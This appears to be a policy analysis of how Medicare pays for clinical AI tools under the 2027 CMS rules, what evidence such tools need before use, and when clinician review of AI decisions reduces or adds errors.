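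When the formula doesn't produce a sensible price, CMS borrows one from another service. In 2022 it priced an AI eye test for people with diabetes by matching it to the practice costs of adjusting a contact lens. CMS was looking for a service that used a similar amount of resources, but the price it chose had little to do with the value of catching eye disease early.

Medicare bases its prices for hospital outpatient care mostly on the costs hospitals report. This works better for software that hospitals pay for per use than for an annual subscription, where the cost per use depends on volume. A $100,000 annual subscription costs $20 per use in a hospital that uses it 5,000 times a year and $200 in one that uses it 500 times. With a single national price, Medicare will overpay the first hospital or underpay the second.

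Doctors also have a financial reason to resist generous payments for software. Kent notes that when CMS changes the relative values of services, it has to offset any effect on total spending of more than $20 million. Medicare and its patients spend roughly $90 billion a year on the physician fee schedule. If new payments for AI added $900 million, CMS would have to cut every other fee by about 1 percent, including fees paid to radiologists who never used the software.

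### The trouble with paying for each use

A fee for each use can give both the hospital that buys an AI tool and the company that makes it an incentive to increase its use. A hospital that receives $950.50 for an analysis it buys for $700 gains $250.50 each time a doctor orders one. Coverage rules limit who qualifies, but they can't remove the incentive to order the analysis for borderline patients.

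Remote monitoring shows how quickly spending can grow. Medicare pays a practice to supply a patient with a connected device, such as a blood pressure cuff, and to follow the readings. HHS's inspector general found that payments for this service rose from $15 million in 2019 to more than $300 million in 2022. About 43 percent of the patients did not receive all three parts of the service, which are setting up the device, supplying it, and using the readings to manage treatment. Some of the growth was surely useful care, and the pandemic encouraged care at a distance. But if many practices did not use the readings to manage treatment, Medicare was paying for data that did not help patients.

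Remote monitoring also pays better than ACCESS. In 2025 a practice could bill about $90 a month for the device and 20 minutes of follow-up, or almost $1,100 a year. For a patient with only high blood pressure, ACCESS pays at most $360 in the first year. A company that can sell its app to practices for remote monitoring therefore has little reason to choose ACCESS, unless it can run its service very cheaply or CMS tightens the rules on monitoring.

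### What CMS changed in November

On 4 November CMS issued its final payment rules for 2027, one for physicians and one for hospital outpatient care. The outpatient rule grew out of a July 2025 request for comment on how Medicare should pay for software. In July 2026 CMS proposed to replace the term "software as a service" with "software as a medical service". Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes the category as software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. CMS proposed to assign such software temporarily to New Technology payment groups.

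The blog post *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) called these measures broad but interim, after a couple of years of patchwork solutions, and noted that CMS had promised a more developed plan for the following year. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August (Health Policy Alternatives, *2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment and Ambulatory Surgical Center Payment Systems*, 2026). The CTA event was nine days later, which may be why Carlton raised questions about payment but answered few of them.

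In November Medicare recognized software as a medical service for payment purposes, Bettelheim reports. This helps companies whose software analyzes scans or other test data in hospitals, because CMS now treats their products as a category rather than a series of exceptions. It doesn't help the blood-pressure app much, because only Congress, not CMS, can add a benefit category.

CMS had also proposed to move laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm to the physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*. One example would be software that calculates a patient's risk from existing test results. Patients pay nothing for most laboratory tests but usually owe 20 percent for services on the physician fee schedule. The change would therefore mean a new bill for patients, and payments for the software would compete with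 doctors' fees.

According to Bettelheim, the physician rule clarified how AI can support prevention in Annual Wellness Visits. In these visits, which Medicare covers once a year, a clinician reviews a patient's risks and plans screening and vaccines. AI could collect the patient's answers beforehand, compare them with the record and list the tests that are due. The practice earns a fee for the whole visit, so it gains if the software saves staff time. The yearly limit prevents it from billing for more visits just because the software makes them quick. CMS can encourage AI this way without setting a price for it, but only for tools that cost less than the staff time they save.

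CMS announced that the rule also established national payment for health and well-being coaching under general supervision, which means a clinician directs the service but need not be present. A coach could use AI to prepare for sessions, much as a doctor could for a wellness visit. But if software did most of the coaching, CMS would face Carlton's question again.

CMS was more cautious about remote monitoring. Many practices hire an outside company to supply the devices and watch the readings, then bill Medicare themselves. In July CMS proposed extra conditions and new prices for monitoring, as well as restrictions on the use of these companies. Landi (2026) reports in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts* that the final rule kept the restrictions but delayed them. The delay appears to last until 2029. It gives small practices more time, since few of them could staff a monitoring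 service alone. But it also lets outside companies keep profiting for two more years from every patient they can persuade a practice to enroll.

CMS is still asking how to value AI. Along with the July physician proposal, it requested comments on the whole system of billing codes and relative values, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (2026). CMS gets much of its advice on values from a committee of doctors, convened by the AMA, that surveys doctors about how long a service takes and how hard it is. These surveys are of limited use for valuing software that works without a doctor, and the committee's members would be advising on the price of something that may replace part of their work. CMS has reason to look for other evidence, such as what hospitals pay for the software and how much clinical time it saves.

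### A separate payment route for AI

Medical device and technology companies have asked CMS for a dedicated payment system for FDA-authorized services based on algorithms. Bettelheim reports that providers also consider current policies too narrow to cover all the AI equipment now available. A 2025 Senate bill, the Health Tech Investment Act, would put the FDA-authorized services in New Technology payment groups for at least five years. The interim policy for 2027 gives the companies part of what they want, but no multiyear guarantee.

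Makers of diagnostic software and the hospitals that use it heavily would gain the most. A reliable price would help startups raise money and hospitals justify the purchase. According to Bettelheim, the Bipartisan Policy Center has found that uncertain payment limits the use of some promising tools and leads health systems to prefer AI for administrative work, which has a more dependable financial return. If hospitals buy AI to improve their billing because they aren't paid for using AI that finds strokes, Medicare's rules are encouraging the less useful product.

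The proposal's weakness is that it relies on FDA authorization, which makers can often get without evidence that patients do better. A guaranteed price would then commit Medicare to years of payments for a product that might not improve anyone's health, and it would remove much of the maker's incentive to find out whether it does.

### Payment for results or for proven value

CMS prefers to pay for outcomes, as it does in ACCESS. This approach benefits companies that can treat people cheaply and patients whose progress is easy to measure. It also protects Medicare from paying in full for software that fails to help. It makes good sense for diabetes or high blood pressure, because one number is a good indicator of how treatment is going.

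Paying for outcomes suits diagnostic software poorly. If AI finds a small bleed on a brain scan, the patient's recovery also depends on the surgeon, the distance to the hospital and luck. CMS could pay the software's maker according to how many bleeds it detects correctly, but somebody would have to establish the right answer for each scan. Outcome payments would also do little for AI that prevents rare events, since a company might treat thousands of patients before anyone could see a difference.

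A third approach, associated with the Peterson Health Technology Institute and the Bipartisan Policy Center, ties payment to proven value. A payer that followed the institute's reviews would pay well for a product with good trials and little or nothing for one that adds cost without improving health. Patients, taxpayers, and companies that already have strong evidence would gain.

The cost would fall on small companies, which would have to pay for a trial before earning anything from Medicare, while large companies could afford to wait. Reviews would also go out of date quickly as models change. Cost plays so little part in Medicare's coverage decisions that CMS would probably need a new law, or a test by its Innovation Center, to refuse payment because a product was poor value.

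These proposals can be combined more easily than their supporters' arguments suggest. CMS could pay a temporary price for a diagnostic tool while its maker runs a trial, then lower or end the payment if the trial shows no benefit. Medicare already does something similar when it covers some treatments only for patients in approved studies. CMS could try this approach when it replaces its interim policy on software, which it has to do anyway. It would need to set the end date and the required evidence at the start, because ending payment becomes much harder once hospitals have bought a tool and doctors rely on it.

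### Whether small hospitals can afford it

The evidence so far supports Bettelheim's doubts about whether rural hospitals and those with many poor patients can adopt AI. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found that AI was much more common in metropolitan areas, in areas with higher incomes, and near academic hospitals. Only the tools for heart disease and diabetic eye disease had passed 10,000 claims.

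A dedicated price would favor hospitals with many patients. Suppose Medicare paid $50 each time a hospital used a tool that cost $100,000 a year. A hospital that used it 5,000 times for Medicare patients would collect $250,000, while one that used it 500 times would collect $25,000 and lose money unless other insurers made up the difference. Makers could partly solve this by charging small hospitals per use, but those hospitals would still need staff to connect the tool to their records and check that it works.

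More than 1,300 of the smallest rural hospitals would not receive the new price. Medicare pays these "critical access hospitals" roughly what their services cost them, outside the ordinary outpatient system. If Medicare patients accounted for half the use of a $100,000 tool, Medicare would cover about $50,000. That is more than the $25,000 in the previous example, but the hospital would still have to find the other half. Setting the right price per use would therefore not help many of the hospitals that have the most trouble attracting specialists.

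Paying for outcomes would be risky for small providers even if they gave good care. Suppose Medicare paid in full only if at least half of a provider's patients met their targets, as ACCESS does, and each patient had a 55 percent chance of success. A provider with 1,000 patients would almost never miss the threshold, but one with 40 would miss it about one time in five by chance. CMS could reduce this risk by letting small providers combine their results or by averaging results over several years.

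Meanwhile, the 2027 rules leave many hospitals and practices with less to spend. Most doctors' baseline rates will fall by 2.3 percent (Blake, 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*). A practice that earned $500,000 from the fee schedule in 2026 would lose about $11,600, before any changes to the rates for particular services. CMS had proposed a 2.4 percent increase in hospitals' outpatient rates (Ropes & Gray, 2026, *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules*), but the final outpatient rule also cuts billions from payments for drugs in the 340B program (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027*). That program lets many hospitals with large numbers of poor patients buy drugs at a discount, and they often use the difference between the discounted price and Medicare's payment to support other services.

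Congress has provided some help through a $50 billion rural health fund, which CMS is distributing to states over five years from 2026. States may spend the money on technology, including AI. It could pay for equipment, training and connecting a tool to a hospital's records, the costs small hospitals find hardest to cover. But subscriptions continue after a grant ends, so a rural hospital that buys AI with this money will need a regular source of payment by 2031.

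## How much evidence should clinical AI need before it is used?

Before Medicare pays for an AI tool, someone has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. At the CTA event, the consultant Marc Paradis wanted policy to anticipate what AI will soon be able to do, while John Whyte, head of the AMA, wanted to start from proof that a tool is safe and helps patients.

### The exchange between Paradis and Whyte

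When the discussion turned to prescription refills, Jesse Ehrenfeld of Aidoc described patients who come in for one and turn out to have a tremor that a doctor notices but the software misses. Paradis thought such limits were temporary. According to Fierce Healthcare, he expected AI to move beyond text and pick up a tremor or a change in someone's voice, and later to detect things that people can't perceive. His example was hyperspectral imaging, which records many more wavelengths of light than the eye can distinguish and could reveal abnormalities during surgery. He said these capabilities would arrive "much faster than we think".

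His best argument is about timing. If a regulator takes three years to write a rule, the rule will apply to products that did not exist when the work began. Evidence also goes out of date. Researchers in Kenya ran a large trial of an assistant built on GPT-4o, and by the time they published it in summer 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models. An agency that relied only on such trials could reject a good tool because an earlier version failed.

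Whyte objected at once, arguing that AI and human intelligence are fundamentally different and that the discussion should be about what evidence on safety and patient outcomes people need to make decisions. He thought AI should meet the same standards as other health care interventions. He added that care often continues over a long period, so success at an isolated task is limited evidence.

A case from the 1980s supports his view. Doctors gave flecainide and similar drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. In a large trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats. AI could fail in a similar way if it found so many harmless abnormalities that patients had risky procedures they didn't need.

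But other health care interventions do not share a single standard. A new drug usually needs trials in patients, most devices reach the market because they resemble an older device, and a surgeon can often try a new technique without anyone's approval. If Whyte meant the standard for drugs, most AI devices now on sale would fall short of it, whereas applying the standard for devices would change little.

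Paradis's surgical example also weakens his case. A doctor can check whether AI has correctly detected a tremor by looking at the patient's hand. If AI finds a pattern in tissue that no surgeon can see, researchers have to test the tissue and follow the patients. AI that goes beyond human senses therefore needs more of the evidence Whyte asked for. Paradis's prediction is a good reason to prepare rules and testing methods early, but it is little help in judging whether a product on sale today is safe.

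### Better than which care?

CMS's better-than-today standard looks like a compromise, but the verdict depends on whose care counts as "today".

Suppose a program decides whether people with a certain symptom need treatment, and it is wrong in 6 percent of cases. Average clinicians are wrong in 8 percent and specialists in 4 percent. Some people get no care at all, so the 20 percent of them who need treatment miss it. Suppose also that 5 percent of clinicians' errors and 5 percent of these missed treatments cause serious harm, compared with 10 percent of the program's errors, because the program sometimes misses an emergency that almost any clinician would catch.

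| Who decides | Wrong decisions per 1,000 patients | Serious harms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 60 | 6 |
| Specialists | 40 | 2 |
| Average clinicians | 80 | 4 |
| Nobody, because the patient gets no care | 200 | 10 |

The program would rank above average clinicians and below specialists if CMS counted errors, but it would be better only than no care if CMS counted serious harms. Compared with average clinicians, it makes a quarter fewer mistakes but causes 50 percent more serious harm. It would cause as much serious harm as they do if about 6.7 percent of its errors were serious, so a fairly small difference in the share of errors that are serious can change whether it ranks above or below them.

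Even giving no care can produce fewer errors than the program. If the symptom is a cough that nearly always clears up, perhaps only 3 percent of people need treatment. Treating no one would then be wrong for 30 people in 1,000, half as many as the program gets wrong. The program could still be worth using if most of its errors were harmless, such as advising an unnecessary appointment.

CMS could instead compare the program with the mix of care that the whole population gets. Suppose 60 percent of patients see an average clinician, 25 percent see a specialist and 15 percent see nobody. Today's mix results in 4.4 serious harms per 1,000 patients. That number would rise to 6 if everyone switched to the program, but fall to 3.8 if only the people without care used it. Because the same program can pass or fail depending on who uses it, CMS would do better to approve particular uses than whole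 products. It would also need a way to stop insurers and clinics from replacing specialists with the program because it is cheaper.

The comparison also changes over time, because clinicians use AI too. If an AI assistant reduced average clinicians' errors by 16 percent, their error rate would fall from 8 to 6.7 percent, and the program's lead would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.7. A fair test would compare the program with clinicians who have the tools they would use without it.

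Errors are much easier to study than serious harms. Researchers need about 2,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 6 percent and 8 percent. They need about 19,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 6 and 4 serious harms per 1,000 patients. A company could therefore show that its program makes fewer mistakes long before anyone could rule out that it does more harm.

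### Five stages of evidence

Researchers usually begin with studies that are cheap and put no patients at risk. The table lists what remains unknown after a good result at each stage.

| Stage | What researchers do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score the AI's answers to written questions | Whether it would ask for the right information if nobody had written the case out |
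| Simulated case | Let the AI question an actor, or a program that plays the patient | Whether it copes with real patients, who may be vague, frightened or forgetful |
| Retrospective study | Run the AI on records of past patients | Whether anyone would have acted on its advice, and with what result |
| Trial in live care | Compare patients treated with and without the AI, preferably assigned at random | Rare harms, long-term effects and results in other places |
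| Monitoring after release | Track errors and injuries in ordinary use | How the same patients would have fared without the AI |

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is a careful benchmark that used 507 cases from a pool written for Kenyan care. Physicians rated answers from five models and from local clinicians without knowing the source of each answer, which kept them from favoring either side. Using local cases also avoided judging Kenyan care by American exam questions. But a written case already supplies the facts, and collecting them is often the hardest part of a visit.

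When testing AI in live care, researchers often randomize clinicians or whole clinics instead of individual patients, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). One reason is that clinicians learn from the AI and would apply what they learned to patients meant to be treated without it.

Researchers must also choose between outcomes they can easily trace to the AI and outcomes that matter most to patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. In such a trial, researchers can easily time the specialist's consultation and attribute any change in its length to the chatbot. Deaths matter far more, but they have many other causes, so a trial needs a great many patients to detect the AI's effect on them.

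### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which produced one of the most striking results of 2026 on simulated cases, makes a language model act as a panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first selects what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam. It then orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in.

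ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the study in *Science* used 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department admission records. Doctors and MAI-DxO started each case with limited information. An AI system with the full record answered their questions and supplied test results, and a second AI system judged the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right in 83.2 percent of the journal cases, compared with an average of 36.1 percent for generalist physicians. In the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80.3 percent and the physicians averaged 46.8 percent.

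The size of the lead depends partly on whether the doctors could use textbooks and online references. They scored 36 percent on the journal cases with them and 22 percent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO was therefore a little more than twice as accurate as doctors who had references and nearly four times as accurate as doctors who did not.

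The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that no specialists took part, although specialists or a team from several fields would usually handle such cases. On the journal cases, MAI-DxO was thus compared with doctors working alone on problems they would normally refer to someone else. MAI-DxO was still 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday practice.

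A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money was right in 81 percent of the journal cases, and Microsoft estimated that its tests cost less than half as much as those ordered by the systems it was compared with. By contrast, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Design may explain part of the difference, since a model that only has to list useful tests is under little pressure to limit their number. Extra tests can catch disease, but they also cause false alarms, and a count of wrong diagnoses includes neither the false alarms nor the cost of the tests.

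IT之家 reported that much of the improvement in MAI-DxO's accuracy came from better underlying models, which supports Paradis. Accuracy will therefore probably keep rising as companies release better models, even if nobody improves Microsoft's method of organizing the questions. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), that method added an average of 11 percentage points to the accuracy of ordinary models.

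Still, this evidence reaches only the second stage. Some of the cases began as real hospital records, but the researchers turned them into simulations and did not measure anyone's health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. The study will show whether the system can handle real patients. To learn whether patients end up healthier, researchers would also need to let its advice affect their care and follow a comparison group.

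### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI in real visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult checks the notes as the officer types. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one if it has a suggestion, and a red alert for a serious concern. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

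*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians judged that those with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. These figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits. The same tool would have less to correct in a clinic that makes fewer mistakes.

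The results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool, so another hospital could buy the same software and get a smaller benefit. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. With the new version, the effect grew after Penda encouraged its use. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, because the share of visits that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45 percent to 35 percent.

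The result also depended on the grader. Treatment errors fell by 13 percent when physicians graded the visits and by 22 percent when a language model did, which is a reason for caution about using AI as a cheap way to evaluate AI. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model, so the independent physicians' ratings are the more credible measure.

The first study took place in live care, but its evidence on patients' health was weak. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

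Other researchers then ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics with more than 9,600 patients. They mainly measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. But NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 percent decrease in failures with AI. The results may point in opposite directions because one of them was adjusted for differences between the groups. Neither was statistically significant.

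The trial found no evidence of harm. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated notes and treatment plans higher when the clinician had AI Consult, without knowing which clinicians had it. The tool cost 4 cents per patient.

The tool may still help patients. The trial had about 4,800 people in each group and a failure rate near 2 percent, so researchers could count on detecting a fall in that rate only if it was more than a third. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. For the same reason, the trial can't rule out a small increase in harm.

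Two weeks is also too short to measure some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success in a trial.

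Of the studies of diagnosis and treatment advice described here, this trial comes closest to what Whyte asked for, because it randomly assigned clinicians in live care and measured patients' health. If by "better" CMS meant better decisions, AI Consult would pass, but the trial did not establish whether it makes patients healthier. Better decisions and no sign of harm are probably enough evidence for a 4-cent tool that only advises a clinician, but they would not be enough for one that treats patients by itself.

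### When patients ask the questions

AI can do well in tests by itself and still fail to help the people who use it. Researchers led by the University of Oxford randomly assigned members of the public to use a language model or another method, such as a web search, in 10 medical scenarios that ranged from a cold to bleeding on the brain. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than the others, Reuters (2026) reported. The models identified the condition in about 95 percent of cases when researchers gave them the scenario directly, but people using the models identified it in only about a third. Users left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. Newer models may ask better questions, but a benchmark that supplies every detail can't test this. The participants were also responding to made-up scenarios, not their own symptoms, so the study reached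 only the simulated stage of testing.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health failed to direct half of the emergencies in clinicians' scenarios to urgent care, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. The study was the first independent evaluation of the tool, which OpenAI had already released to a small group of users. The test needed no patients, so it could have been run before the release.

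When an AI treats patients directly, a trial can measure whether their health improves. In the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, people with depression who used it improved more than those on a waiting list. But a waiting list is close to no care, and the result doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

Waiting for more evidence can also harm patients. Suppose a million people a year could use a new tool, and current care causes 4 serious harms per 1,000 patients. If the tool would lower that to 3, each year of waiting would result in 1,000 avoidable serious harms. If it would raise the number to 6, each year of early use would cause 2,000 additional harms. With these numbers, early use is expected to prevent more harm than it causes only if the chance that the tool helps is greater than two in three. Good benchmark scores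 alone rarely justify that much confidence, since even the improved decisions in Kenya led to no detectable improvement in health.

But patients often don't have to wait for the evidence, because half of them get the tool during the trial. Detecting a rise from 4 to 6 serious harms per 1,000 patients takes about 39,000 patients, which is two weeks of enrollment at a million patients a year. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so it could in principle enroll 139,000 people in less than five months. Following them up would take longer and cost money, and a trial that randomized whole clinics instead of individual patients would need more people. Even so, a health system that plans to introduce a tool everywhere could start with a random half of its clinics and learn a great deal at little extra cost.

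This approach also addresses much of Paradis's complaint about timing, because results could arrive while the model is still in use. When a better model came out, the company could first repeat the benchmarks and simulated cases, then run another trial if the tool behaved differently or could do new things.

A fair comparison may become harder to make as more clinicians use AI products, because researchers will have trouble finding a group that works without them. OpenAI now offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified US medical professionals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

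The amount of evidence required should depend on how a tool is used. In February, AMIA, the professional association for medical informatics, asked HHS for a framework of this kind, which it called "risk-based" and "evidence-driven" (AMIA, 2026). The case for starting early is strongest for tools like AI Consult, which costs little and leaves a clinician in charge. It is also strong where patients would otherwise see nobody. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may matter most for access to care. A company could reasonably offer a tool in such places after good simulated and retrospective results, provided it keeps collecting data and can withdraw the tool quickly.

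Whyte's standard fits best where patients already get decent care or where a mistake can cause lasting injury. AI that decides whether to give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke needs a trial, because a wrong decision can kill within hours. AI that screens people who feel well also needs a trial, because they lose less by waiting for one and false alarms could lead to tests and treatment they never needed.

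The blood-pressure app could need more or less evidence depending on the patient. The 72-year-old woman already has doctors who treat her, and too high a dose could make her faint and break a hip. For patients like her, the company should run a randomized trial comparing the app with ordinary care, and measure falls as well as blood pressure. Someone whose pressure has been 180 for a year and who can't get an appointment has more to gain from the app and is at greater risk while waiting. The company could offer that person earlier access to a version limited to low doses of well-understood drugs, with a clinician available for warning signs such as dizziness.

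## When does a clinician's review make AI safer?

A clinician who checks an AI tool can catch its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. At the CTA event, Jesse Ehrenfeld and Laura Adams disagreed about when such checks are worth having.

Ehrenfeld, of Aidoc, used his example of a patient with a tremor to argue that even a prescription refill can require a doctor's judgment, because an autonomous system can't consider information it doesn't have. Fierce Healthcare reported that he wanted AI to help doctors treat more people, as long as difficult cases could still reach a doctor.

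Adams, of the National Academy of Medicine, challenged the assumption that a clinician should always be involved in AI decisions. She argued that reviewing every decision could cause delays and waste effort, particularly where AI already performs well, as in image analysis. She wanted to find out when a clinician's involvement improves outcomes and when it reduces the benefit of AI.

They were partly talking about different situations. In Ehrenfeld's example, the doctor knows something the software doesn't because the patient is in the room, whereas in image analysis the radiologist and the software mostly look at the same picture. A doctor who approves refills from an online queue won't see a tremor either. The example therefore supports examining some patients in person, but gives little reason to have a doctor click "approve" on every refill.

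### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the clinician does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or changes every output before it takes effect | It is slow, and attention fades when nearly every output is right |
| Review of flagged cases | Decides only the cases that the AI or a fixed rule passes on | Errors that look routine get through |
| Audit of samples | Checks some decisions after they have taken effect | It comes too late for the patients already affected |
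| No review | Steps in only if someone reports a problem | Safety depends on earlier testing and on complaints |

Suppose the blood-pressure app recommends raising the 72-year-old woman's dose. If a doctor must approve each action, she waits for the new dose, perhaps for an hour or perhaps a week. If a doctor reviews only flagged cases, the dose changes at once unless something in her answers or records triggers a review. A fixed trigger, such as any report of dizziness, is more dependable than the AI's confidence estimate, because the AI can be wrong even when that estimate is high. But the dizziness trigger won't work if nobody has asked her about dizziness.

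An audit is good at detecting a general decline in accuracy. Suppose the app makes 1,000 dose decisions a month, a doctor audits 100 of them, and the company investigates whenever the doctor finds at least 10 errors. If the error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the first monthly audit would have about a 55 percent chance of triggering an investigation. If the rate stayed at 5 percent, false alarms would occur in about 3 percent of months. Audits are much worse at finding rare but serious errors. If one decision in 1,000 caused serious harm, the audit would find such a case about once every ten months, by which time about ten patients would have been seriously harmed.

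Somebody also has to do the auditing. In a January 2026 poll of 328 medical group leaders, 20 percent had formal AI policies or governance and 56 percent had none, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). For many practices, approving each action may be the only form of oversight they can start immediately, because it requires no statistics or committee.

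### When review adds errors

Whether approval of each action reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overrule. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the rate of AI errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the rate of errors they introduce. Review lowers the error rate only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which means e·c > (1 − e)·w.

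Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers correct 60 percent of its errors. The error rate rises from 5 to 5.8 percent if they also overrule 4 percent of its correct outputs, but falls to 3.9 percent if they overrule only 2 percent. This two-point difference has a large effect because the AI produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 cases. The last row assumes that the AI flags 200 cases, which contain 35 of its 50 errors, and that reviewers look only at the flagged cases.

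| Arrangement | AI errors that remain | Errors reviewers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Review of every case, w = 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Review of every case, w = 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Review of 200 flagged cases, w = 4% | 29 | 7 | 36 |

Reviewers who make the results worse by checking every case can therefore improve them by checking only the doubtful ones, with a fifth of the work. This is the best argument for Adams's position. It assumes that the AI flags most of its errors and that reviewers perform as well on flagged cases as on the rest, although flagged cases are often harder.

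Equivalently, review helps when the AI's error rate e is above w/(c + w). For reviewers who correct 60 percent of errors and overrule 2 percent of correct outputs, that threshold is about 3.2 percent. If a better model were wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the same reviewers would raise the number of errors from 10 per 1,000 to about 24. A rule that requires a doctor's approval can therefore protect patients at first but harm them once the AI improves, even if the doctors are as good as before.

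All of this assumes that every error does equal harm, which is rarely true. When reviewers overrule 4 percent of correct outputs, they remove 30 errors and add 38. Review would still reduce total harm if the errors removed were, on average, at least 1.3 times as harmful as those added. For example, a doctor who stops a dangerous dose may reduce total harm even if they needlessly delay a few safe ones.

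Reviews also take clinicians' time: at two minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours. In the favorable example, where errors fall from 50 to 39, that is about three hours for each error avoided. The time would be well spent if the error were a missed stroke, but not if it were the wrong cream for a mild rash.

### Doctors with AI and AI alone

In several experiments, doctors who used AI did worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

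Better design can narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a system that compared its analysis with theirs and explained where they differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, and those who used ordinary references scored 75 percent. The AI alone scored about 90 percent. Both experiments used written cases and models that newer ones have since surpassed. Microsoft's MAI-DxO far outperformed physicians on simulated cases, which suggests that doctors now have less to add on such tasks.

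The pattern extends beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found a reason for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve them. The researchers concluded that it was usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. That conclusion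 supports Adams on review, but the benefit of knowing the patient's history supports Ehrenfeld.

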